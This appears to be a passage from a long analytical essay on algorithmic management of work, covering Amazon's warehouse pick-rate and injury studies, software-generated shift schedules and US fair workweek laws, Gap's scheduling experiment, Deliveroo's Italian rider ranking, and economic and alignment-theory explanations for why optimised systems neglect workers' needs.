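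The limit would still make each picker safer, and the additional staff might otherwise have done equally risky jobs elsewhere. But strain depends on how hard each pick is as well as on the number of picks. Amazon says that software now directs workers to store and collect goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. If force accumulates evenly with each pick, 2,398 of the easier picks strain the back about as much as 2,278 of the old ones. That is a real gain, but only about a quarter of the reduction Elderwand called for.

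Amazon tested software to enforce the limit on picks and says it did not work. An Amazon witness explained that the tool could not hold workers to the maximum, so the trial did not establish whether fewer picks would prevent injuries.

### Amazon's counter-study

In 2022, Soteria's researchers again linked speed to injuries at robotic warehouses. They proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new rack reached a worker. Amazon's head of workplace safety asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI's economists, engineers and scientists examined data from May 2020 to March 2022 and reached a very different conclusion.

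Core AI found no statistically significant causal effect of speed on injuries. In its data, faster workers were injured less often, and those who averaged 250 units an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team proposed that workers differ in "frailty", their intrinsic likelihood of injury, and that less skilled workers tend to be both slower and more often hurt. It recommended against the gaps between racks, and Amazon dropped the idea.

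Amazon considers Soteria debunked. Austin Nichols of Core AI testified that the earlier team had failed to account for factors that affect both pace and injuries, and he rejected its conclusion that pausing discipline had reduced injuries. Amazon also says that it never used the Soteria paper, and that a Washington State judge who heard this evidence found that regulators had not proved the company's pace was hazardous.

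The objection about confounding is a good one. Soteria's data came from a very unusual period for work, and its results for warnings and leave could both arise even if management had no effect on injuries. Core AI's explanation is also plausible when put in terms of skill rather than "frailty". An experienced picker reaches for boxes without twisting and doesn't waste movements, which makes the picker both faster and safer. If most of the variation in speed comes from skill, slowing everyone down might prevent few injuries. Anyone who thinks pace is dangerous has to explain why the slowest workers in Core AI's data were hurt so much more often than the fast ones.

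However, the study tested only the proposal for gaps between racks, so it cannot refute the case for the pause in discipline or the additional leave. It also came two years after leaders had rejected those ideas. The Senate HELP Committee suspects that Amazon commissioned it to discredit Soteria. The documents do not prove this, and a company is entitled to check research before slowing down its warehouses. Core AI's researchers acknowledged the more important problems themselves.

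### Actual speed and required speed

Core AI had data on how many units workers handled but not on their targets, which could affect injuries separately. Under a target of 250 units an hour, a worker who comfortably picks 300 may be in no danger, while one who struggles to reach 200 is rushing all day. Core AI conceded in its report that workers with high targets may hurry and get hurt more often as a result.

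An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that two warehouses are alike except for their targets, which are 200 and 300 picks an hour. In each, half of the pickers are new and half are experienced:

| Pickers | Target per hour | Actual picks per hour | Injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, first warehouse | 200 | 120 | 6 |
| Experienced, first warehouse | 200 | 220 | 2 |
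| New, second warehouse | 300 | 180 | 12 |
| Experienced, second warehouse | 300 | 330 | 4 |

The higher target doubles the injury rate for both new and experienced pickers. But an analyst who groups all the workers together and looks only at actual speed will find nine injuries per 100 workers among those who make fewer than 200 picks an hour, and only three per 100 among the faster ones. The analyst may well conclude that speed is harmless or even protective, because differences in workers' skill hide the effect of the target.

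Comparing experienced pickers only with one another would solve the problem in this example, but not where an injury itself makes people slower. A worker in Pennsylvania told the Senate staff that he used to make 212 picks an hour and could manage only 55 several months after hurting his shoulder. Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so it compared each injury with the worker's speed on the same day. If a picker strains her back at 300 picks an hour on Monday, slows to 120 as the pain grows, and reports the injury on Friday, the data will show an injury at 120. If this happens often, slow work will appear dangerous even though the injuries happened during fast work. Core AI's report also mentions this possibility.

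By the same logic, the data can also exaggerate the harm from pace. The doubled risk that Soteria found after a warning may partly reflect workers who were slow because they were already hurt. Both teams tried to learn about required pace from records that don't separate the effects of skill, pain and speed. Their opposite conclusions are less contradictory than they seem, because faster workers could have fewer injuries even if a higher target injures more people.

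Core AI suggested testing more paid breaks or more flexible leave. Amazon instead approved a 2023 trial that held short safety meetings every two weeks, rather than every four, for people in their first six months. The company concluded that the additional meetings reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders. That fits the idea that skill protects people, since newcomers have the most to learn. But workers told Senate staff that the lifting technique in the meetings' videos takes too long to use at the required rate. If so, a lower required rate might make the training more effective.

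### A trial that could settle it

Changing the required pace at random would separate its effect on injuries from the effects of other factors. Amazon could choose some of its warehouses by lottery, lower their targets for a year at the same pay, and leave the rest as they are. Workers in the two groups would then have similar skill and injury histories on average. Lowering targets rather than raising them avoids exposing anyone to additional risk for research. Other warehouses could keep their targets but suspend warnings for working too slowly, to show whether the target itself or the fear of missing it does more harm.

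The researchers would need data on each worker's target, actual speed, hours and experience, and would have to follow the same people throughout, including those who quit. Independent staff would also need to ask workers about pain and examine a sample of them, because logged injuries alone could mislead. A worker who no longer fears a warning might report a sore wrist sooner, which would make the gentler policy look worse.

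By a standard formula, such a trial would need roughly 10,500 full-time workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% fall in MSDs, assuming a rate of about 3.7 per 100 workers a year. Detecting a 4% fall would take about 260,000 in each group. Randomising whole warehouses would raise both numbers, because people in the same building share many of the same risks. Amazon's US operations employed the equivalent of about 650,000 full-time workers in 2024, so it could readily test whether Elderwand delivers the promised 19% fall, but testing for the 4% fall would take most of its workforce. Few other employers could test for even the 19% fall on their own.

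## Schedules set by software

A lower target gives a picker more time to recover during a shift, but the rota determines the time to recover between shifts. Software now draws up many rotas. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) reports that 34% of 1,273 US workers surveyed said an automated system set their schedule all or some of the time. This included 30% of White workers, 46% of Hispanic workers and 52% of Black workers, a gap the think tank attributes to the kinds of jobs they hold. Some respondents may have guessed, since workers do not always see how a manager produces the rota.

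### From a sales forecast to a rota

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how large US retailers, including the clothing chain Gap, make a schedule. The finance department starts with sales or customer numbers from the same week of the previous year and adjusts them for factors such as business trends and the weather. A formula converts this forecast into hours of labour. The software then assigns the hours, first to full-time staff and then to part-timers, according to their stated availability. Part-timers usually offer more time than the shop needs, so each gets only a few hours.

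To decide when people should work, the software divides the day into short intervals. If it forecasts 60 customers in an hour and one worker can serve 20, the shop needs three workers for that hour. Choosing the shifts is then an optimisation problem. The objective, or the quantity that the software makes as small as possible, is the wage bill:

total cost = sum of c(w, s) × x(w, s) over all workers w and shifts s

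Here c(w, s) is what it costs to have worker w work shift s, and x(w, s) is 1 if the worker gets that shift and 0 otherwise. The software looks for the cheapest set of assignments that respects certain constraints, or limits it may not cross:

- In every interval, at least as many people are at work as the forecast requires.
- Nobody works at a time when they have said they are unavailable.
- Nobody works more than one shift a day or exceeds their weekly maximum.

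Suppose a small shop needs one person for each of three shifts: Friday's closing shift (2 p.m. to 10 p.m.), Saturday's opening shift (7 a.m. to 3 p.m.) and Saturday's closing shift (2 p.m. to 10 p.m.). Ana earns $16 an hour and Cara earns $20, and both can work at any time. Ben earns $18 but is free only on Saturday afternoon and evening.

| Rota | Friday close | Saturday opening | Saturday close | Wages |
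|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | Ana | Ana | Ben | $400 |
| Cheapest with 11 hours' rest | Ana | Cara | Ana | $416 |
| With 11 hours' rest and a shift for Ben | Ana | Cara | Ben | $432 |

The cheapest rota has Ana finish at 10 p.m. and start again at 7 a.m., a pattern that American shop workers call a "clopening". If she lives an hour away, she has seven hours at home to eat, wash and sleep. To prevent this, the firm can add a constraint for every pair of shifts, s and s′, that are less than 11 hours apart:

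x(w, s) + x(w, s′) ≤ 1

No worker can then have both shifts. The cheapest rota now costs $416, or 4% more. Ana still works 16 hours, but Ben loses his only shift to her. Letting him keep it raises the cost to $432, 8% above the original. A rule that protects one worker's sleep can therefore reduce another worker's pay, unless the firm also protects workers' hours. In a shop with more staff, the extra cost would often be smaller because more people could open on Saturday.

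Some laws permit a short gap between shifts if the employer pays extra for it. In this shop, the software would still give Ana both shifts if the extra pay were less than $16, and would switch to the $416 rota if it were more.

### Four problems that need different rules

Ana's short night is only one way a schedule can harm someone. A worker may also have too few hours, hours that vary, or too little notice of their shifts. A rule that solves one of these problems may not help with the others.

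*How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?* (Lambert, Henly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a worker with the same five hours every week. The schedule is stable and predictable, but the worker may not earn enough to pay the rent. This worker needs a guaranteed minimum number of hours or first claim on new shifts, rather than more notice.

Variable hours make income vary and make it hard to hold a second job. In a representative US survey from 2016 that Williams and colleagues cite, 80% of hourly workers said their hours changed from week to week, by an average of 38% of their usual hours, or about 11 hours for someone who usually works 30. Only 17% said they decided their own hours. An employer can address this by giving people the same shifts each week, or at least a written estimate of their normal hours.

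Short notice mainly disrupts childcare, classes and other plans. In the same survey, 28% of hourly workers knew their schedule three days ahead or less. The usual remedy is to require employers to publish the rota by a deadline and pay extra for later changes. But a worker who learns of a clopening two weeks in advance still gets only nine hours between closing and opening, so the rules also need to set a minimum rest period between shifts.

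### Nine hours between shifts

The EU's Working Time Directive requires at least 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, but 23% of EU workers get less than that at least once a month, according to *Shift Schedule With Fewer Short Daily Rest Periods and Sickness Absence* (Djupedal, Harris and colleagues, 2025). Among health workers in Scandinavia, 63% to 83% regularly get less, usually because a morning shift follows an evening one.

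Djupedal and colleagues ran a trial at a Norwegian university hospital to test whether fewer short gaps would reduce sickness absence. They randomly assigned 66 units either to keep their usual schedules or to remove as many short gaps as possible for six months. The units had 811 nurses and other staff who worked at least 80% of full time. Staff shortages and late changes made it impossible to remove every short gap, but the average fell from 18 per person to nine.

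Sickness absence rose in both groups between the comparison period a year earlier and the trial. The five-month total rose from 2.6 days per person to 5.4 in units with the usual schedules, and from 3.9 to 4.5 in units with fewer short gaps. Absence in the second group was 44% lower than it would have been had it grown as fast as in the first. That figure depends heavily on the different starting points, because the groups differed by only 0.9 days during the trial. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for earlier absence, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

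In *Effects of a work schedule with abated quick returns on insomnia* (2024), the same team reported a small improvement in insomnia, although fewer than half of those who completed the first questionnaire completed the second. Staff on the new schedules were less likely to report worse sleep, but more likely to call their schedule unfavourable, find shifts harder to swap and say that continuity of patient care had suffered. Some people like short gaps between shifts because they fit the working week into fewer days and leave longer stretches off.

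In studies of Nordic employment records, staff with up to about four short gaps between shifts a month, or 50 a year, had less sickness absence than those with none, while those with more had a higher risk. Healthier people may be more willing to accept a few short gaps, so these records do not prove that a few are safe. Djupedal and colleagues recommend using short gaps sparingly rather than banning them, which is reasonable on this evidence. A scheduler could apply that advice by capping the number per month.

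### Scheduling laws in American cities

San Francisco passed the first US law on predictable schedules, and about ten cities and the state of Oregon now have one. These "fair workweek" laws mostly cover large shop and restaurant chains. Seattle, Chicago and New York's fast-food law require 14 days' notice, but New York's separate law for shops requires only 72 hours. Employers generally have to pay extra when a manager adds or moves hours after the deadline, and part of the lost wages when a manager cuts them. Workers can refuse hours that were not on the original schedule. In Seattle and Chicago, they can also refuse a shift that starts less than 10 hours after their last one, and employers must pay them extra if they accept. New York's fast-food law has the same rule with an 11-hour limit. New York's law for shops doesn't require rest between shifts or extra pay for changes, but it bans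 on-call shifts and late cuts in hours.

Seattle's law took effect in July 2017 and required its own evaluation (The Shift Project, *Seattle’s Secure Scheduling Ordinance*). The Shift Project, run by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco, surveys shop and restaurant workers recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) used these surveys to compare Seattle workers with employees of the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas, before the law took effect and up to two years afterward.

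Relative to the other cities, the share of Seattle workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 11 percentage points, and the share whose shifts changed at the last minute without extra pay fell by 13. The share who slept well rose by 11 points, and the share who had trouble affording food, housing, bills or medical care fell by 10. Psychological distress did not change measurably. Clopenings fell by 6 points, but this could have been chance. Two years after the law began, more than 40% of covered workers still got less than two weeks' notice.

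Comparing the same companies is a strength of this study, because head offices set many scheduling practices. The improvement in finances may partly reflect the premium pay rather than steadier hours. Harknett and colleagues also project that removing all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31% to 80%. Workers had averaged nearly three kinds, and the law lowered that average by only 0.5, so the projection assumes a drop about six times as large as the one they observed.

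*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) has since extended the comparison to Seattle, Oregon, New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. It uses answers from more than 87,000 workers between 2017 and 2023, and for New York it covers only the fast-food law.

| Worker's schedule | Before the laws | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | up 13 points |
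| A clopening in the past month | 45% | down 8 points |
| A change to a shift's timing in the past month | 65% | down 6 to 7 points |
| A cancelled shift in the past month | 15% | no clear effect |
| An on-call shift in the past month | 24% | no clear effect |
| Usual weekly hours | 33.6 | no clear effect |

The laws therefore helped with notice and rest but not with short hours, although most of them require employers to offer new shifts to existing staff first. Schneider and colleagues found no sign that employers cut wages or benefits to pay for the changes. They surveyed only people with jobs, so they could not test whether the laws reduced employment, but they cite another study that found no reduction in New York. They also cite research linking four of the laws to more involuntary part-time work, but object that its author could not reliably tell which workers the laws covered. Only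 about 1% of the people who saw the advertisements for their own survey completed it, which is a weakness of their sample.

The effect on notice ranged from about 5 points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York, where the city has won large settlements from employers. Schneider and colleagues suggest that strong enforcement explains the difference, but they did not measure enforcement directly. Lambert and colleagues surveyed 1,781 workers in and around three of the cities and found a clear effect only in Seattle. In New York, 31% of covered fast-food workers reported two weeks' notice, within 5 points of the share in nearby areas without the law. They had no data from before the laws, so they would have missed an improvement in New York if workers there had started out with less notice than those nearby. Neither survey used a random sample, and the size of New York's gain remains uncertain.

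Employers pay the premiums inconsistently. Among covered workers whose manager had added or moved hours, 60% received the extra pay, compared with 38% of those in similar jobs outside the city limits. For shifts too close together, the figures were 63% and 50%. But only 32% of covered workers who were sent home early got the compensation they were due, almost the same as the 31% outside. Lambert and colleagues suggest that employers may not realise that they owe the money even when the worker is happy to leave.

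The right to refuse extra hours looks the weakest. Of covered workers who had turned down a manager's request in the past three months, 85% reported at least one bad consequence, compared with 76% of workers outside the cities. Over a third said they then got fewer or worse hours. Because hours in these jobs vary so much, some workers may have blamed the refusal for a bad week that would have come anyway. The same variation makes it hard for an inspector to prove retaliation.

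### The experiment at Gap

Employers can also stabilise schedules voluntarily, and Gap let Williams and colleagues test whether this would hurt its business. The experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 shops around San Francisco and Chicago. The researchers randomly assigned 25 shops to treatment or control and added three pilot shops to the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment shops and nine controls. Gap had just abolished on-call shifts and introduced two weeks' notice of schedules in all its US shops, so the experiment does not measure the effect of either change.

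Managers in the treatment shops tried to standardise shift start and end times and to give people the same shifts each week. They offered a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week, though not as a firm guarantee. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Thirteen of the shops also received money for one or two extra people during a regular four-hour period each day.

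The 2018 report put the rise in median sales at 7%. The later, peer-reviewed analysis by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) found that sales rose by only 3.3% and labour use fell by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. Harknett and colleagues also report that employees slept better.

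This is strong evidence that steadier schedules don't have to cost a retailer money. It is weaker evidence that steadiness alone raised sales, because extra staff at busy times could have raised them even if everyone else's schedule had stayed the same. The schedules also changed only modestly, with the week-to-week variation in hours falling by about 4% for an employee with average experience.

The core group got more hours, but the average employee did not. In the second quarter of 2016, staff in the treatment shops worked about 90 minutes a week less than those in the control shops. About half of the part-timers wanted more hours, and for them the company's savings on labour meant lost pay.

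### Flexibility and who controls it

Retailers argue that they need flexible schedules because customer numbers vary through the day. Quinyx, which sells scheduling software, cites a study of 41 shops in one chain, all of which had too few staff during their busiest three hours of the day and too many at other times. Matching staff to customers better would help both shoppers and profits. But a peak that comes at the same time every day does not require an unpredictable rota, since the same people can cover it each week. Short shifts are harder to avoid, because covering a three-hour peak efficiently requires them. A rule requiring advance notice of shifts therefore costs a retailer less than a guarantee of hours.

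At Gap, changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed deliveries and promotions after managers had published the rota. One manager had four days' notice of a visit by company leaders and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare. Some of the variation came from staff who called in sick or could not work as planned, which no scheduling policy can prevent entirely.

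Many workers want some variation themselves. Nearly half of Gap's part-timers had a second job, and 62% of those with access to the swapping app used it to offer or pick up a shift. In the weeks they used it, they worked an average of one hour less than scheduled. Lambert and colleagues call variation flexibility when the worker controls it and instability when the employer does.

City laws try to make this distinction with exceptions. Seattle requires no premium when a worker volunteers to cover for an absent colleague after a message to the whole staff, and Chicago requires none for some changes that both sides agree to in writing. New York's fast-food law requires the premium even if the worker wants the extra hours. This makes it harder for managers to pass off pressure as consent, but it may also discourage them from offering hours that workers want.

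A nine-hour gap between shifts cuts into sleep at any shop, so employers' objection that one rule will not suit every shop is a poor argument against a minimum rest period. Shops do differ in why staff leave. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes a study of 280 million shifts at 20 US retail chains, which found that earlier schedules and fewer clopenings do not reduce turnover in any simple way, and that the causes of turnover differ between sites. A firm therefore has good reason to study its own records before deciding how to keep staff.

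Managers already change the schedules that software produces. Williams and colleagues cite research at another retailer where managers edited 70% of schedules. At the department store chain Belk, gross profit rose by 2% within months after managers began overriding about half of the automated schedules, according to the University of North Carolina's business school (UNC Kenan-Flagler, 2015). There was no comparison group, so the rise could have had other causes. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* provides better evidence from a field experiment at a spare parts chain, where letting staff adjust the forecasts raised profits by 4.92%. However, that experiment concerned stock rather than rotas, which also have to suit the people who work them.

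A manager may override the software's schedule to spare a worker from closing the shop one night and opening it the next morning, or to punish her for refusing to do so. At Gap, managers often changed schedules because the software treated employees as interchangeable and did not account for their skills. They also had to override it to give people the same shifts again, because it could not copy a schedule from one week to the next. Steadier schedules later saved managers time. At one medium-sized shop, the time a manager spent on each schedule fell from three or four hours to an hour and a half.

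## Why needs are left out

In the three-shift example, the software gave Ana nine hours between closing and opening because that rota was the cheapest and no constraint ruled it out. Nobody had to want her tired. The same reasoning can explain why a toilet visit counts as idle time, or why a picking target leaves no room for rest. It may be called the omission argument:

1. A firm sets its system to make a measured quantity, such as picks per hour or the wage bill, as large or as small as possible.
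2. The need does not enter that quantity, and no constraint protects it.
3. The need and the quantity compete for the same minutes or the same effort.
4. The system, or a manager who works to its figures, therefore cuts into the need until something resists, such as a law, a union, resignations or the worker's body.

The argument applies to a human supervisor tracking hourly totals as well as to a program, and it does not assume malice. But it depends on every premise, and the third can be false. Better lighting, for example, helps a picker's eyes and also speeds up picking. In the field trials at a meat plant and among data-entry staff, extra breaks caused no measurable loss of output, so an employer there who cared only about output had no reason to refuse them. However, a firm that never varies its breaks would not learn this and might still refuse them.

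### A picker's rest in numbers

Suppose a picker takes 10 seconds per item and each pick earns the firm 10 cents. A minute of rest then costs the firm six picks, or 60 cents. Suppose also that the first minute of rest in an hour is worth $2.00 to the picker, the second $1.60, the third $1.20, the fourth 80 cents, the fifth 40 cents and the sixth nothing. (Putting a price on rest is a simplification, since a need is more than what somebody would pay for.)

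| Rest per hour | Picks per hour | Cost to the firm | Worth to the picker | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 minutes | 348 | $1.20 | $3.60 | $2.40 |
| 4 minutes | 336 | $2.40 | $5.60 | $3.20 |
| 6 minutes | 324 | $3.60 | $6.00 | $2.40 |

Four minutes of break time is best for the firm and the picker combined. Software that maximises picks allows none, which earns the firm an extra $2.40 an hour and costs the picker $5.60. If pickers quit whenever they get less than two minutes, and the firm cannot replace them, it has to allow two.

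### What the employer cannot measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models workers who divide their effort between tasks the employer can measure and tasks it cannot. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission on measured output, and workers decide how to spread their effort by weighing the pay against the burden of the work. If all the tasks draw on the same limited attention, a higher commission leads workers to put less effort into the tasks the employer cannot measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect students' curiosity, and workers on piece rates may neglect quality or the care of machines.

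If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, and the worker does some of both, the best commission per unit of effort works out as:

commission = B₁ − B₂ × D

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and D is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose a unit of effort on speed is worth $1 to a warehouse, a unit of careful lifting is worth 80 cents in avoided injuries, and each unit of speed displaces half a unit of care. The best commission is then 60 cents instead of the full dollar. If care is worth $2, the commission falls to zero and the employer should pay a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even where they could measure output well.

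The employer in this model sees the danger and weakens the incentive for speed, but only to protect something it values itself. If injuries cost the employer nothing, B₂ is zero, and the formula gives no reason to weaken the incentive. By this formula, a need is most at risk where neglecting it costs the employer nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider personal activities at work, such as private phone calls. They assume that an employer can ban an activity more easily than ration it. A salesperson on commission should get more freedom than an office worker on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to work. On this logic, rules against idle time suit hourly paid pickers, who earn little extra by working faster. But a warehouse that also ranks pickers by speed and disciplines the slowest restores much of the pressure that hourly pay removes,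 while keeping the restrictions.

### Objectives with missing parts

A result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the last step of the omission argument exact. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. If the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest level. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, so it would not yet have finished optimising.

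Under a second theorem, the person's losses grow without limit if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. In the picker's example, rest cannot fall below zero, so the combined loss stops at $3.20 an hour, but a damaged spine can cost far more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with software that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but the objective includes only two of these. Whichever two the designer picks, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. A firm that judges a new target by its first month could therefore miss a later decline.

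The theorems rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the machine optimises to the limit, whereas a warehouse system can change only a few things, such as targets and assignments. They also assume that, in the final state, one attribute can improve only if another gets worse, which rules out a break that raises output enough to make up for the lost time. Most importantly, they assume that the missing attributes matter to the machine's own user, who forgot to mention them. A firm may knowingly leave out its workers' rest because the harm falls on them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines misalignment more broadly, as a gap between a system's objective and "the true welfare of relevant humans", but a theorem cannot settle whether warehouse pickers count among those humans.

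A firm can also measure the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly can lead a system to pursue it and never reach the goal. In a warehouse, low idle time is a means to high output. Every break adds to idle time, even when the picker returns fresher and makes up the lost work, so a firm that penalises idle time for its own sake can cut breaks without gaining any output.

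### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

In Italy, the food delivery company Deliveroo used a ranking to determine when riders could book work. In a court dispute over the ranking, Deliveroo said it had nothing to do with Frank, the software that assigned orders, though commentators often call the software in the case "Frank". According to the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), signed on 31 December 2020, the calendar for the following week opened on Mondays at 11 a.m. for the 15% of riders with the best statistics. The next 25% could book from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m., by which time others had taken many of the sessions. One rider testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third.

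A rider's statistics measured reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation depended on how often the rider was available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings between 8 and 10 p.m. Neither measure took account of why a rider was absent, so riders who had a fever, were on strike or did not feel like working all lost the same points, and then lost access to work. The rider who testified said that late cancellations had lowered his reliability from 86% to 81%, which moved him from the second group to the third.

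Three trade unions sued Deliveroo, which replied that riders could log in without booking, and that anyone who was ill or on strike could log in and deliver nothing. The judge, Chiara Zompì, rejected both points. Sessions open without booking were probably scarce in some areas, and riders had to be inside the delivery zone to log in, which someone ill in bed could not do. Deliveroo also never explained exactly how it calculated the statistics. Under Italian discrimination law, the unions needed only to present facts that made discrimination plausible, and the company then had to disprove it.

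So far the case closely fits the omission argument. The score counted attendance, so riders who missed work through illness were penalised even though no one had singled them out. Zompì therefore found indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

But Deliveroo's witness said the company did excuse absences when an accident on one shift prevented a rider from working the next, or when its system crashed. In those cases, staff could run a program that simulated attendance and restored the rider's statistics. Deliveroo's internal procedures allowed no other exceptions. Zompì concluded that the company could have taken other reasons into account and had made a "conscious choice" not to. She awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website. Deliveroo had already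 stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020.

The two exceptions were probably easier to check than a claim of illness. A company can see its own system crash, but a sick rider has to supply proof that somebody must read. This could justify asking for a doctor's note, but hardly treating every illness as unreliability. Deliveroo's main defence, however, was that a firm dealing with self-employed people had no reason to ask why they were absent. The omission therefore followed from Deliveroo's view of what it owed its riders, which better measurement alone would not have changed. The ruling does not show how much harm the ranking did, because the unions did not have to identify riders who had lost work.

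Legal commentators have stressed different parts of the decision. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, traces the potential for discrimination to the software's "blindness". Fernández Sánchez (2021) calls the algorithm "conscious" in the title of *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo*. Fassina describes the ranking as a new form of disciplinary power, hidden in a digital program, that punishes riders by taking away chances to work.

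### Neglect as a choice

Fassina's reading belongs to an older tradition that explains neglect by who has power over the work. In *Why Organized Labor Opposes Scientific Management* (1916), the American economist Robert Hoxie concluded that unions and Taylor's scientific management had incompatible principles, because scientific management constantly changes the work while unions want fixed and uniform conditions. A union can defend a rest allowance more easily if the job stays the same. Amazon's former practice of recalculating targets from the previous five weeks' rates, for example, left no lasting target to bargain over.

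The best-known later version is Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, a Marxist study from 1974. As *Defending Marx and Braverman* summarises his thesis, employers increase their control by separating the planning of work from its execution. Links' *The raw material of exploitation* adds that Braverman saw these methods as a way to control workers as well as costs. A picker whose scanner chooses every shelf and sets the pace does very little of the planning. Woodcock (2020) applies the theme of control to delivery platforms in *The Algorithmic Panopticon at Deliveroo*. The title refers to a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching.

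On this view, firms leave out rest because the people who set the objective do not suffer the resulting tiredness or have to answer to the workers who do. The strongest evidence is how managers respond when told about a harm. Amazon's leaders rejected Project Soteria's safety proposals because the proposals would reduce output, so ignorance cannot explain that decision. *Physiological Science and Scientific Management in the Progressive Era* (Derickson, 2011) describes an earlier case from the First World War, when American physiologists on a Committee on Industrial Fatigue offered employers research on tired workers, along with a sharp critique of Taylor's methods. Corporate managers found few practical uses for what the committee offered. Some of the advice may have been impractical, but employers had the chance to learn about fatigue.

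The power explanation can also be overstated. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, found that the systems factories adopted only superficially resembled Taylor's descriptions. He sees Taylor's system mainly as an answer to problems of coordination, and only secondarily as a way to manage labour. The lawyer Louis Brandeis, who supported scientific management, denied that its aim was "speeding up". In *Organized Labor and Efficiency*, he argued that it made heavy demands on managers first. Taylor prescribed rest for his pig-iron handlers and had a man with a watch enforce it. The workers did not decide when to sit down, which fits the power explanation in one respect, but the example also shows that managers with nearly complete control may provide for a need when they expect it to raise output.

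### Wages, injuries and the freedom to leave

Many economists would doubt that firms can neglect needs at so little cost. A firm must compensate injured workers and loses their working time, and it must recruit and train replacements for exhausted workers who quit. Workers who know that a job is harsh will demand more money or go elsewhere. Holmstrom and Milgrom build this into their model, where workers turn down a job unless total pay makes up for the burden of the work. In the picker's example, a firm that took away all four minutes of rest would have to pay $5.60 more an hour to keep the picker but would gain only $2.40 in extra picks, so it would not cut the rest time. Taylor was similarly confident, writing in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that the true interests of employers and employees were the same.

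The objection is right that needs do not have to appear in the software's objective if they reach the firm through its costs. How much protection this gives depends on how much of the worker's loss the firm ends up paying for. A firm that maximises profit will allow another minute of rest as long as its share of that minute's worth to the picker exceeds 60 cents:

| Firm's share of the picker's loss | Rest the firm allows | Combined loss compared with four minutes |
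|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 minutes | none |
| 60% | 3 minutes | $0.20 an hour |
| 40% | 2 minutes | $0.80 an hour |
| 25% | none | $3.20 an hour |

A share well below 100% can still prevent most of the harm, which supports the economists' case. But there are several reasons to expect a low share in warehouse work. Applicants may not learn how fast the pace is until they have started. Workers with few other employers nearby, or with rent due soon, cannot easily leave. Back damage that builds up slowly may become disabling only after the worker has moved to another firm, which then bears the cost. Wages also depend on what most applicants will accept, so they do little for anyone who needs more rest or toilet visits than most.

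The people who make the decisions may also not bear the costs. If a warehouse manager is responsible for output while another department pays for injuries, the manager's situation resembles the bottom row of the table, even when the second row describes the company as a whole.

Weak competition can allow firms to keep neglecting workers even when the neglect is wasteful. Fifth Estate's *Unionism and Taylorism* quotes the management writer C. Bertrand Thompson, who observed in 1917 that most firms using scientific management were in a "quasi-monopoly position" and had no need to lower their prices. The magazine, which is partisan, infers that Taylorism was more a social and political project than an economic one, but that does not follow, because a monopolist also profits from lower costs. Thompson's remark does suggest that such firms could have survived some costly mistakes in how they treated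 their workers.

### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations lead to different predictions about what a firm will do when it discovers it has been harming its workers. If the cause was an oversight, the firm should act once it has the figures, at least where the remedy is cheap. Gap's experiment fits this explanation, since steadier schedules raised productivity but it took outside researchers to test them. Power is a poor explanation for neglect that lowers a firm's own sales, because the firm gains nothing from it. Amazon's response to Soteria fits the power explanation better.

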